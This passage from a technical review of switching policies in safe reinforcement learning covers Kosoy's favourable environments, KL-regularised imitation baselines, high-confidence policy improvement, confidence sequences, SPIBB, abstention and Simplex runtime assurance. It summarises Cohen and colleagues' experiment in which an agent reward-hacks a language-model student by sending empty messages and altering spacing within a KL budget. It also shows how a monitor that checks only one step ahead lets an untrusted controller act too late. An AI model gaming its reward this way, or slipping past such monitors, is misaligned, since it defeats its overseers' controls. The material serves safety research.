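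Kosoy then tried to describe a favourable environment. Suppose there is a sequence of learning algorithms A₀, A₁, A₂ and so on, each more powerful than the last. A₀ falls into traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step, and it runs for a time T₀ short enough that ε₀T₀ is far below 1. A₁ then takes over, uses what A₀ observed, and has its own low rate ε₁. The same holds for each later algorithm.

This is a chain of switching policies, in which each algorithm is the baseline for the next. The trigger is a clock, so each algorithm runs for a fixed time whatever it observes. Kosoy presents the chain as a condition that the environment must satisfy, not as a design to build. With ε₀ = 0.00001 and T₀ = 1,000, the first stage has a risk of about 1%. The total risk is at most ε₀T₀ + ε₁T₁ + ε₂T₂ + …, so in an endless chain the rates εₙ must fall faster than the running times Tₙ grow. If the chain ends,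 its last algorithm runs forever, and its risk accumulates as false triggers do.

The critic doubted that our world satisfies the condition, since most species have gone extinct and nobody can test theories of deterrence by starting nuclear wars. Kosoy agreed that nobody should run such tests, because knowledge from earlier levels already shows that nuclear war is a bad idea. Kosoy's aim was to describe environments in which agents always gain such knowledge in time. The critic then asked about an agent that gives a 5% chance to nuclear war being beneficial. An agent that explores by sampling from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, would start a war with a probability of 5% in each learning period. If its beliefs did not change, war would be more likely than not within 14 periods. Kosoy expected, but did not prove, that such an agent would discard the dangerous hypothesis before acting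 on it, because under that hypothesis its initial peaceful policy would be losing value much faster.

Kosoy also conceded two points that matter for any switching policy. First, assuming that knowledge always arrives in time may amount to assuming that the environment is learnable, which was what needed explaining. Second, requiring only that a safe baseline exist rules out almost nothing, because for any learnable class the learning algorithm can serve as its own baseline. The requirement is meaningful only if the baseline must be simpler than the agent, for example by using less computation.

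The critic seems to have the stronger position on safety. An agent built for favourable environments gives no protection in an unfavourable one, and it cannot test which kind it is in without running the risk. But the critic also listed features of our world that help: physical laws are the same everywhere, most effects are local, and small systems can serve as models of large ones. Engineers rely on the last when they test a scale model before building a bridge. The designers of a switching policy must identify the particular evidence that will arrive while the baseline runs, as the green light did, which is a narrower requirement than a theory of favourable worlds.

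### Safe from where, and for how long

A policy β is safe from a history h, to within δ, if following β from h onwards causes a catastrophe with probability at most δ. Describing a policy only as "safe" is incomplete because the claim also depends on the starting point and the duration.

The most obvious baseline, doing nothing, often fails this test. A car that does nothing is safe when parked but will crash within seconds in moving traffic. Kosoy posed a version of HeavenHell in which the agent goes to Hell automatically unless it presses one of two buttons within a minute. No baseline is safe in that version, and inaction is the only policy certain to end in disaster.

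Even a good baseline may be safe only from some states. In Moldovan and Abbeel's example of a novice pilot, cutting the engine is harmless just above the ground but fatal at 100 metres. This limitation matters little while the baseline is in control, provided the agent starts in the region where the baseline is safe and never leaves it. Engineers can sometimes prove that a backup controller has such a region. But if the preferred policy acts first, it may lead the agent out of the region before the baseline takes over.

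A human baseline can have the same limitation. Kosoy's critic imagined an AI that starts building a nuclear reactor, then hands control to a human who does not understand reactors. Acting alone, the human would never have caused an accident, because they would never have started building a reactor. Their good record covers only the situations that their own decisions lead to.

Waiting is also less safe when outside dangers grow while the agent follows β, as when a fire spreads or a disease progresses. Suppose the chance of disaster is 0.01% in the first step and rises by 0.01 percentage points at each later step. The total risk is then about 0.5% over 10 steps, 2% over 20 and 8% over 40. Because doubling the wait roughly quadruples the risk, a slow but reliable trigger can be more dangerous than a fast one that is sometimes wrong.

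### Imitations of a trusted policy

If no simple rule is safe, designers can train a model to predict what a trusted human would do and use its predictions as the baseline. Developers of language models have done something similar: they train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it by reinforcement learning with a penalty for straying from the original model. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

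KL(π‖β) = E[log(π(actions) / β(actions))], averaged over actions drawn from π

The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. An action that is impossible under the baseline β stays impossible under any policy π with a finite divergence from β. A limit on the divergence gives less protection against actions that are only rare under β. Making a one-in-a-million outcome certain takes a divergence of 13.8 nats, and 10 nats is enough to raise its probability to about 76%.

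*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem when β is only a learned imitation of the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted human never takes some disastrous action, but the imitation takes it with probability 1%. The imitation is still excellent by the usual measure of training error, with a divergence of 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the human, because the agent sometimes does what the human never would.

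In familiar situations, more data will reduce such errors. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns unfamiliar ones. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the human and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For any hypothesis ν that fits the data and any event E that has never happened, there is another hypothesis, ν′, that agrees with ν until E happens and from then on predicts the actions that pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible. The data cannot distinguish the two because E has not happened. ν′ is less probable only because its program is longer, and if it needs Δ extra bits, its probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.

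The hypothesis ν′ is itself a switching policy, with the human as its baseline and E as its trigger. When E occurs, the imitator has to give some probability to the idea that the human will now behave in this way. An agent can seize on that probability and maximise its reward at a cost of at most Δ bits of divergence. Here

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the agent's reward function, c is a number needed in the search for a high-reward policy, and d is a small constant. The formula contains nothing about how well the human behaved. More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one remaining grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

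The theorem does not rule out safety under a tight budget. If Δ is 100 bits, its guarantee that a dangerous policy exists applies only to agents with a budget of about 69 nats or more. The theorem also concerns a predictor that no computer can run, so the experiment is needed to show whether anything similar happens with a real one.

In the experiment, an agent played the teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without fine-tuning, played the student and was also the agent's baseline. After each student reply, a second program rated how positive the reply was on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Episodes lasted 256 tokens (pieces of words), and the agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

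The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages because the student then tended to reply with silence, and the rating program gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the baseline predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies, and therefore more rewards, into the episode.

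A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would feature a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the agent was much further from the people whose text trained the model than from the model. They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts:

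| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Baseline against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Spreading the same total budget over a longer conversation left silence about as frequent at 10 nats and made it more frequent at 20. A per-token limit, which is common in practice, can therefore be misleading, because the agent uses budget once to leave the baseline's usual behaviour, and a longer episode gives it more time to benefit.

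The evidence is limited to three runs with 20 nats and three with 10, after a fourth was excluded because it had learned too little, and the harm was that a teacher was rude. The experiment also did not test the claim that high-reward policies are simple because they are optimal, since silence is simple whether or not it is optimal. However, it confirmed that an optimiser can, with a small KL divergence, turn an imitation towards simple behaviour that the imitated people would hardly ever show.

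The result is less damaging to a switching policy that follows the imitation unmodified until the trigger, because such an agent does not search for the imitation's errors and makes them only as often as the imitation does. But these errors still accumulate over a long run, and the imitation's past record does not show how it will behave after an event unlike any in its training data.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose that under one hypothesis a driver brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1, while under another the driver brakes with probability 0.7 and continues with probability 0.3. The imitator then brakes with probability 0.7, never swerves or continues, and asks the human for help with the remaining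 probability of 0.3. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. The designer can make this condition as likely as desired. When it holds, an agent that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the human.

The agent has to ask less and less often, since the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, but it can still make many requests. For example, a probability that falls as t^(−0.4) meets this condition and produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. The exact method also requires too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it. They suggest that a set of separately trained models might be a step in the right direction, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all fail to account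 for the same possibility.

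## Switching when the data favour a new policy

In the green-light example, the agent knew in advance how probable the light was in each world. A real agent usually has only a record of what it did under the baseline and what happened next, but it can use a statistical test on that record as its trigger. It follows the baseline until the data show, with a stated probability of error, that a particular candidate policy is better.

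### Valuing a policy without running it

The data come from the baseline β, but the test concerns the candidate π. Importance weighting corrects for the difference. The agent multiplies the return R of each recorded episode by a weight:

w = the product, over all steps t, of π(aₜ | sₜ) / β(aₜ | sₜ)

An episode that π would produce three times as often as β therefore counts three times. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the agent does not need to know them. The expected value of X = wR equals V(π), provided that β has some chance of taking every action that π might take.

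Suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time and action B 70% of the time, and the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The baseline chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so its value is 0.54. The candidate always chooses B. The weight is then 5 for episodes with B and 0 for episodes with A, so X is 5 in the 14% of episodes where the baseline chose B and succeeded, and 0 in the rest. Its mean is 0.7, the candidate's true value. But its standard deviation is 1.73, so over 100 episodes the standard error of the mean is 0.17, about as large as the candidate's improvement of 0.16 over the baseline.

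### High-confidence policy improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built a procedure on these weighted returns. The user sets a required value, normally the baseline's, and an error probability δ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose one candidate, the policy with the highest predicted value among those predicted to pass the test.
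3. Use the test set to compute a number that is below the candidate's true value with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Switch to the candidate if this lower bound reaches the required value, and otherwise keep the baseline.

The split matters because each test can pass a bad policy with probability δ. If the agent tested two policies on the same data and accepted either, its chance of accepting a bad one could be as high as 2δ, and a search through thousands of policies would almost certainly find one that passed by chance. With the split, the agent tests only one policy on the test set.

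The lower bound comes from the same three researchers' *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). For n test episodes it is

X̄ − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here X̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the weighted returns after the agent lowers every value above c to c. Because the returns are never negative, this capping can only lower the mean, so the bound remains valid. Capping also stops a few very large weights from dominating the result. The agent chooses c using a separate 5% of the test data.

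In the example with A and B, no weighted return exceeds 5, so we can take c = 5. With δ = 5%, and if successes occur exactly as often as expected, the results are:

| Test episodes | Lower bound on the candidate's value | Decision (baseline's value 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.40 | Keep the baseline |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | Keep the baseline |
| 2,000 | 0.57 | Switch |
| 5,000 | 0.62 | Switch |

The agent first switches at about 1,350 test episodes. Longer episodes make this much harder because the weights multiply across choices. With ten such choices per episode, the baseline would choose B every time in only about one episode in 10 million, and that episode would have a weight of almost 10 million.

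Thomas and colleagues also tried two less cautious bounds, a t-test and a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Both rely on approximations. On artificial data resembling weighted returns, with the allowed error rate set at 5%, the exact bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, while the bootstrap erred about 5% of the time. But the exact bound needed more data. In Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill, it took 900 episodes to produce an improvement, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate policy. The bootstrap could justify an improvement after as few as 50.

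The safety guarantee covers only a policy's average return, so a policy that usually does slightly better than the baseline but occasionally crashes can pass. The guarantee also assumes that the environment will be the same in future episodes as in the recorded ones.

### Looking at the data more than once

If the test fails, the natural response is to collect more data and test again. Thomas and colleagues proposed a version called Daedalus that does this after every batch of episodes, and stated that the probability of ever accepting a bad policy in k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. At δ = 5%, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds, when it no longer guarantees anything. The version of Daedalus used in the experiments also reused old test data, which weakens the guarantee further. Its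 observed error rate was still below 0.6% in Mountain Car and zero in a gridworld and a simulation of online advertising, probably because the tests were conservative.

With a less conservative test, errors would accumulate over repeated checks, as false triggers do. They accumulate more slowly if the agent adds new data to the old, because successive tests then share data. For an ordinary two-sided 5% test on normally distributed data, ten evenly spaced checks of this kind produce at least one false result about 19% of the time. The probability still approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely, because random variation eventually makes the running average look significant.

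An ordinary confidence interval holds at a sample size fixed in advance, whereas the agent stops when the result looks good. In *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the remedy, a confidence sequence. The two guarantees differ in where the words "for every" stand:

- Confidence interval: for every n, P(V(π) is in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.
- Confidence sequence: P(for every n, V(π) is in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − δ.

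The second condition is equivalent to validity at every stopping time, which a trigger requires. The agent can therefore check the interval after each episode and switch as soon as the whole interval lies above the baseline's value.

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct such a sequence by imagining a gambler who bets against the claim that the candidate's value is v. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and after each episode the fortune is multiplied by

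1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(X − v)

The gambler may choose the stakes λ₁ and λ₂ using only past episodes, and may never risk more than the whole fortune. If the claim is true, both brackets average zero, because the weights average 1 and the weighted returns average v. The game is then fair, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence consists of all values v for which the fortune has not yet reached 1/δ.

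In the example, the agent tests the claim that the candidate is no better than 0.54. Let λ₁ be 0 and λ₂ be 0.066, about the best stake for these probabilities. Each success with B then multiplies the fortune by 1.29, and every other episode multiplies it by 0.96. The fortune grows by about 0.5% per episode on average and typically reaches 20, the threshold for δ = 5%, after about 600 episodes. In practice, the agent has to learn the right stake, so the switch will take longer, but a poor stake does not raise the error rate.

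Karampatziakis and colleagues apply this to what they call gated deployment. The existing policy collects data while the candidate is held back, and the candidate replaces it only when the test rejects the hypothesis that the existing policy is better. This is a switching policy whose probability of a false trigger, meaning a switch to a candidate whose average reward is no better, stays below δ however long the agent waits.

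Both papers deal with contextual bandits, in which the agent sees a situation, acts once, receives a reward and moves on to the next situation. Waudby-Smith and colleagues let situations drift over time but assume that the agent's actions don't affect which ones come next. An agent that can enter a trap violates this assumption unless it can treat a whole episode as one action and start afresh after each, in which case the weights multiply as before.

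A valid test can also leave the agent waiting too long. *The Challenger* (Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues, 2025) studies companies that already use one predictive model and are training a second, the challenger, on newly available data. At each review, the company can switch to the challenger, discard it or pay to collect more data. In a credit-scoring study, a rule that relied on the latest estimates sometimes discarded good challengers because early results were noisy. A rule that extrapolated how fast the challenger was improving came close to the best possible timing. A failed test is therefore weak evidence against a candidate policy, especially one that is still learning.

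### Switching state by state

Testing a complete policy means accepting or rejecting it as a whole, even though the data may be plentiful in some states and scarce in others. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) presents a method, SPIBB, that decides separately for each combination of state and action. SPIBB counts how often each combination occurs in the data. Where the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions looks best.

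For example, suppose the baseline takes four actions in some state with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first two are well tested. The new policy keeps 0.2 and 0.1 for the last two and gives the remaining 0.7 to the better of the first two. If the agent keeps collecting data and retraining, each combination of state and action has its own trigger, which fires when the count for that combination reaches N.

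The copying rule corrects a common mistake of ordinary learners. If the baseline rarely takes some action, even a large dataset may contain it only once or twice. If those attempts happen to turn out well, the action gets a high estimated value, and a learner that maximises that estimate will choose it every time. SPIBB requires more evidence before taking the action more often than the baseline does.

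Laroche and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 squares where the baseline had a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. In each of 100,000 runs, they generated a new dataset and trained each algorithm on it. They also averaged the results of the worst 1% of runs. An ordinary learner improved on the baseline on average but fell far below it in the worst runs, sometimes even with very large datasets. SPIBB almost always matched or beat the baseline, falling slightly below it only with a low threshold and ten recorded episodes. In a simulated helicopter task, a standard deep-learning method did worse than the baseline on average, while the neural-network version of SPIBB did better.

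The theory is much weaker than these results. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's by no more than

(4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2SA · 2ˢ/δ)) − (the improvement predicted from the data)

where V is the largest possible discounted return, S the number of states (also the exponent, written ˢ) and A the number of actions. In the grid, V is 1, γ is 0.95, S is 25 and A is 4. With δ = 5% and N = 20, one of the thresholds in the experiments, the first term is about 128, although no policy can lose more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million observations. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at practical thresholds is therefore experimental, and it comes from small simulated problems.

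For a fixed V, SPIBB's possible shortfall grows only in proportion to the horizon, whereas the amount of data that importance weighting needs can grow exponentially with the horizon. But SPIBB has to learn a model of the environment, and its guarantee covers only environments with finitely many states.

Later versions relax the original assumptions. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) replace the sharp threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows, so the agent can make small changes where it has some data. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) address the case where nobody has written the baseline down, as when the data record the decisions of doctors or farmers. They estimate the baseline from the data and prove a guarantee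 relative to the true baseline, with little loss of performance in their experiments.

### Abstaining where good policies disagree

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) combines testing a complete policy with copying the baseline where data are scarce. It covers one-off decisions, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. The learned policy may treat, not treat or abstain. During learning, abstaining earns the average result of the two options plus a small bonus p.

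The algorithm splits its data in half. It uses the first half to find the policy that seems best and all policies that are nearly as good. For each nearly-as-good policy, it builds a new policy that abstains on every patient to whom that policy and the seemingly best one would assign different treatments. It then uses the second half to choose the best of these abstaining policies. The agent thus abstains where the data are insufficient to determine which good policy is right, without estimating the treatment's effect on each patient.

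With a fixed bonus, the regret bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n patients, compared with the usual 1/√n without one. Four times as much data therefore cuts the bound to a quarter instead of a half. Part of this gain comes from how regret is defined, since the agent earns the bonus for abstaining. The bonus can still have a practical meaning. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, if abstaining means tossing a coin between the two options, maximising value with bonus p is equivalent to maximising the worst-case value when outcomes may shift by up to 2p after training.

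To get a policy that a hospital could use, they replace each abstention with the baseline's decision and test on separate data whether the result beats the baseline. They repeat this for k bonuses, from the smallest, which changes the most decisions, to the largest, and accept the first policy that passes. Since this gives k chances of a false pass, each test uses an error probability of δ/k. With five bonuses and δ = 5%, a policy has to beat the baseline by 2.33 standard errors instead of the 1.64 needed for a single test.

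Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on artificial patients with five random characteristics, two of which determined whether the treatment helped. They varied the noise in the outcomes and the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and used datasets of 200 to 5,000 patients. The number of repetitions per setting is given as 100 in the main text and 500 in the appendix. They compared their method with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement and with a simpler method that tests whichever policy looks best on the training data.

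Across more than 2,000 repetitions, the abstaining method chose a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended. The simpler method did better with 500 patients or fewer, but from 1,000 patients on, the abstaining method found improvements most often and made the largest average gains. The conditions were favourable, however, because every patient had at least a 10% chance of receiving each option, so the data covered both well. A mistake also meant only a lower average outcome, since nothing in the simulation could cause a catastrophe.

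### Learning with neither data nor an advisor

The methods so far start with a record of the baseline taking the candidate's actions. A baseline that does nothing never produces such a record, however long the agent waits. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent in this position that also has no advisor to ask. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, a point in n-dimensional space, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut call the existing policy the baseline, but in this report it is the preferred policy and abstaining is the baseline.

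Since abstaining reveals nothing about committing, the agent can learn only by taking risks. Four assumptions make some of these risks acceptable:

- Committing has a positive expected reward at the origin, which represents the most familiar input.
- The expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.
- The inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution.
- The random noise in the rewards has thin tails, so huge losses do not strike by bad luck at an otherwise good input.

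Together, the first two assumptions limit the possible damage. At distance d from the origin, the expected loss from committing is less than Ld.

Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary but sometimes insufficient. If inputs can be so extreme that their average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret for some rewards. If every input lies at distance T, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose about LT, and the agent cannot tell which without trying, as in the version of HeavenHell with a safe action.

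Their algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes with sides of T^(−1/(n+2)) and tracks the average reward from committing in each cube. It commits in a cube until that average, plus a margin for statistical error and another for variation within the cube, falls below zero, and then abstains there permanently. Inside the ball, the agent therefore runs the preferred policy by default and stops using it in a cube when it has evidence of harm there. When T is a million rounds, the radius is 13.8, so one commitment has an expected loss of little more than 13.8L.

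The expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance from the origin ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise. The first term covers mistakes inside the ball, and the second covers opportunities missed outside it. The regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution, but the average loss per round may fall very slowly. Ignoring constants, the first term in one dimension is larger than T itself after a million rounds, 43% of T after a billion and 8% after a trillion. Every added dimension makes this worse.

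The algorithm also needs to know L and σ in advance, and it depends heavily on L. If the reward drops sharply within the ball, the agent may discover this by incurring the loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is irreparable, because any fixed loss becomes negligible over a long enough run. This is reasonable for financial losses but not for deaths, and they suggest that future work model catastrophes as traps instead.

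### Disasters missing from the baseline's data

Rare disasters are the main weakness of statistical triggers. If B in the earlier example with A and B also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster with a return of −10,000, its value would fall by about 1, and switching to it would be a serious mistake. But the 2,000 test episodes that justified the switch contain only about 400 uses of B, and there is a 96% chance that none of them would end in disaster. B would then pass the test as before.

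The lower bound holds only if the user has rescaled the returns so that the worst possible one is 0. With a worst return of −10,000, this rescaling shrinks B's advantage from 0.16 to 0.000016, and the agent needs over 100 billion episodes to detect it, even if B is harmless. A better estimator would need far fewer, but any method that relies on data alone must still rule out a 1.6 in 100,000 risk of disaster, which would cancel B's advantage. By a standard rule, n trials without a disaster show with 95% confidence that the risk is below about 3/n, so ruling out this risk takes about 190,000 uses of B, or 940,000 episodes of the baseline.

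A safer baseline would make the problem worse. If it chose B once in 1,000 episodes, collecting the same evidence would take 190 million episodes. If B is dangerous, a baseline that chooses it often enough to measure the danger will itself cause disasters. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a medical example in which most patients receive a new treatment with probability 1/5, but a small high-risk group receives it with probability 1/1,000. Each treated patient in that group has a weight of 1,000. Their intervals depend on the observed variation rather than this worst-case weight, so they can be much narrower. This helps in estimating the average effect, but the data still provide the least information about the patients the treatment is most likely to harm.

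Actions that the baseline never takes are less of a problem. High-confidence policy improvement in effect treats them as having the worst possible return, because they contribute nothing to the average, and SPIBB never takes them. But this protection depends on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose a doctor often prescribes each of two drugs but never both together, and the state leaves out what the patient is already taking. Both drugs then look well tested in every state, and SPIBB may prescribe them together.

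Knowledge of such dangers has to come from a source other than the baseline's record. Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that designers can supply a simple model of the part of the environment that matters for safety, since they would have to understand it before deployment anyway. With this model, the agent can move from a conservative policy to a greedy one during training without violating its safety constraints. Because the model already covers the dangers, the agent can use data to learn which actions earn more reward.

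## Monitors and backup controllers in physical systems

Engineers who build aircraft and robots often have the simple safety model that Simão assumes. They know how fast a machine can brake or turn long before they know how well a new controller will steer it. In runtime assurance, a monitor uses such a model while the machine is running. The preferred but untrusted controller runs by default, and the monitor triggers a switch to a simpler, verified backup controller when continuing could become dangerous.

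*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 200 papers on runtime assurance since 2020. *GURU* (2026) lists flight control and spacecraft among the applications and notes that an aviation standard for learned components is still in development.

### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) developed in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* so that factories could upgrade software without stopping production. In one anecdote, a line manager refused a proven improvement because the last change to the control code had halted the process and cost thousands of dollars. Running several copies of a controller and following the majority does not solve this problem, because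 upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect and a faulty upgrade to the majority brings the system down.

Simplex combines two different controllers instead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) names its three parts:

- a high-performance controller, which has no guarantee of safety
- a safe controller, which is simple and can handle dangerous situations
- a safety monitor, which decides which of the two is in control

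The backup does not have to do the same job as the untrusted controller. A car's backup may only be able to stop the car, while the untrusted controller can drive it across a city. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum. They invited audience members to rewrite the controller while it ran and insert any bugs they liked, but the pendulum's control never got worse.

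The best-known account is Sha's "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes the approach as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

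### When the untrusted controller may act

A monitor that checks only whether the next state is safe can act too late. Miller and colleagues show this with a system of three states. In the first state, the backup controller stays put and the untrusted controller moves to the second. The monitor allows this move because the second state is harmless in itself, but both controllers lead from there to a crash. Checking two or ten steps ahead does not solve the problem in general, because a crash may become unavoidable even earlier.

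The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could still save the system. A set of states R is recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and the backup, starting anywhere in R, always stays in R. Let Reach(s, T) be every state that the system could get into within time T from state s, whatever the untrusted controller does. If the monitor checks the system every T seconds, the rule is:

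The untrusted controller may act from s until the next check only if Reach(s, T) lies entirely within R.

Suppose the system starts in R. If the untrusted controller acts, the rule keeps the system in R until the next check. If the backup acts, the system stays in R by the definition of R. The system therefore never leaves R and never reaches an unsafe state. The only assumption needed about the untrusted controller is which actions are physically possible, so the argument holds even if the controller is a neural network that nobody understands.

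R can be much smaller than the set of states that look safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) simulates an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The backup controller turns off the pump but cannot remove insulin already delivered, so a patient whose blood sugar is still normal may already be outside R.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the calculation is simple. Suppose the car travels at v = 20 m/s, the backup brakes at b = 5 m/s², and the untrusted controller can accelerate at up to a = 2 m/s². The braking distance from 20 m/s is v²/(2b) = 40 m. But before the next check the car may come closer and also speed up, so the gap to the obstacle must be at least

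vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b)

| Time between checks | Distance covered before the next check | Braking distance after that | Smallest permissible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 2.0 m | 40.8 m | 42.8 m |
| 0.5 s | 10.3 m | 44.1 m | 54.4 m |
| 1 s | 21.0 m | 48.4 m | 69.4 m |

If a monitor checked every 0.1 seconds and responded only to a collision predicted before the next check, it would not intervene until the gap was 2 m, about 38 m too late.

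*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a programming framework for robots, checks two intervals ahead instead of one, so that the backup has time to start running. This raises the smallest gap in the first row to 45.7 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut of shrinking R by the furthest the state can move in one time step and switching as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

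The rule can be needlessly strict. In a variant of their three-state system, Miller and colleagues let the untrusted controller return from the second state to the first. That controller could then run forever without a crash, but the monitor never allows it to start because the backup would fail in the second state.

### Returning control to the untrusted controller

In the original Simplex design, once the backup controller took over, the untrusted controller stayed off until somebody turned it back on. Later systems return control automatically, because otherwise one brief alarm could leave a robot on its backup for the rest of a mission. This return moves control from the safe controller to the preferred one, as when an agent switches from its safe baseline to its preferred policy.

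The simplest return rule would be to give control back to the untrusted controller once the forward switching condition no longer holds. Suppose the car above checks every 0.1 seconds and the backup takes over at a gap of 42.8 m, just under the limit. After one interval of braking, the car is slow enough to pass the check again. If the untrusted controller then accelerates as hard as it can, the backup has to take over at the next check. The car can still stop, but with 6 cm to spare instead of 2.8 m. Other systems can switch between the two controllers many times like this.

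Designers prevent rapid switching between the two controllers by leaving a gap between the condition for switching to the backup and the condition for switching back, much as a thermostat turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Phan and colleagues did this for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. The backup took over when the rover came too close to an obstacle, at a threshold distance that depended on its speed and was at most 0.41 m. The untrusted controller regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. The rover needs five time steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 m, so the backup will not have to take over again for at least four steps.

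For their artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues instead simulated the next ten time units under the untrusted controller and returned control to it only if the simulation showed no new switch to the backup. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes the return depend on how long the backup has been in control.

The backup also has to reach a state where it can hand back control. A rover that only stops in front of a wall will stay there forever. The rover's backup therefore brakes, turns to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives slowly away until it meets the return condition or has to brake again. Desai and colleagues formally require that, from every safe state, the backup eventually reaches a stricter set of states from which no controller can leave the safe states within two check intervals.

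Desai and colleagues measured how much such a scheme slows a simulated drone. A flight between four points took 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, 14 seconds with switching and 24 seconds with the backup alone. The untrusted controller sometimes collided with obstacles when used alone. In 104 hours of simulated surveillance flights with switching, untrusted controllers were in control more than 96% of the time.

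Returning control by mistake does little harm here because the monitor keeps running and can take control back at the next check. A switching policy that releases the preferred policy permanently cannot undo a false trigger, so its trigger needs much stronger evidence. Keeping the monitor running after the release removes most of this difficulty, but only where designers can compute a recoverable set.

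### Monitoring an agent while it learns

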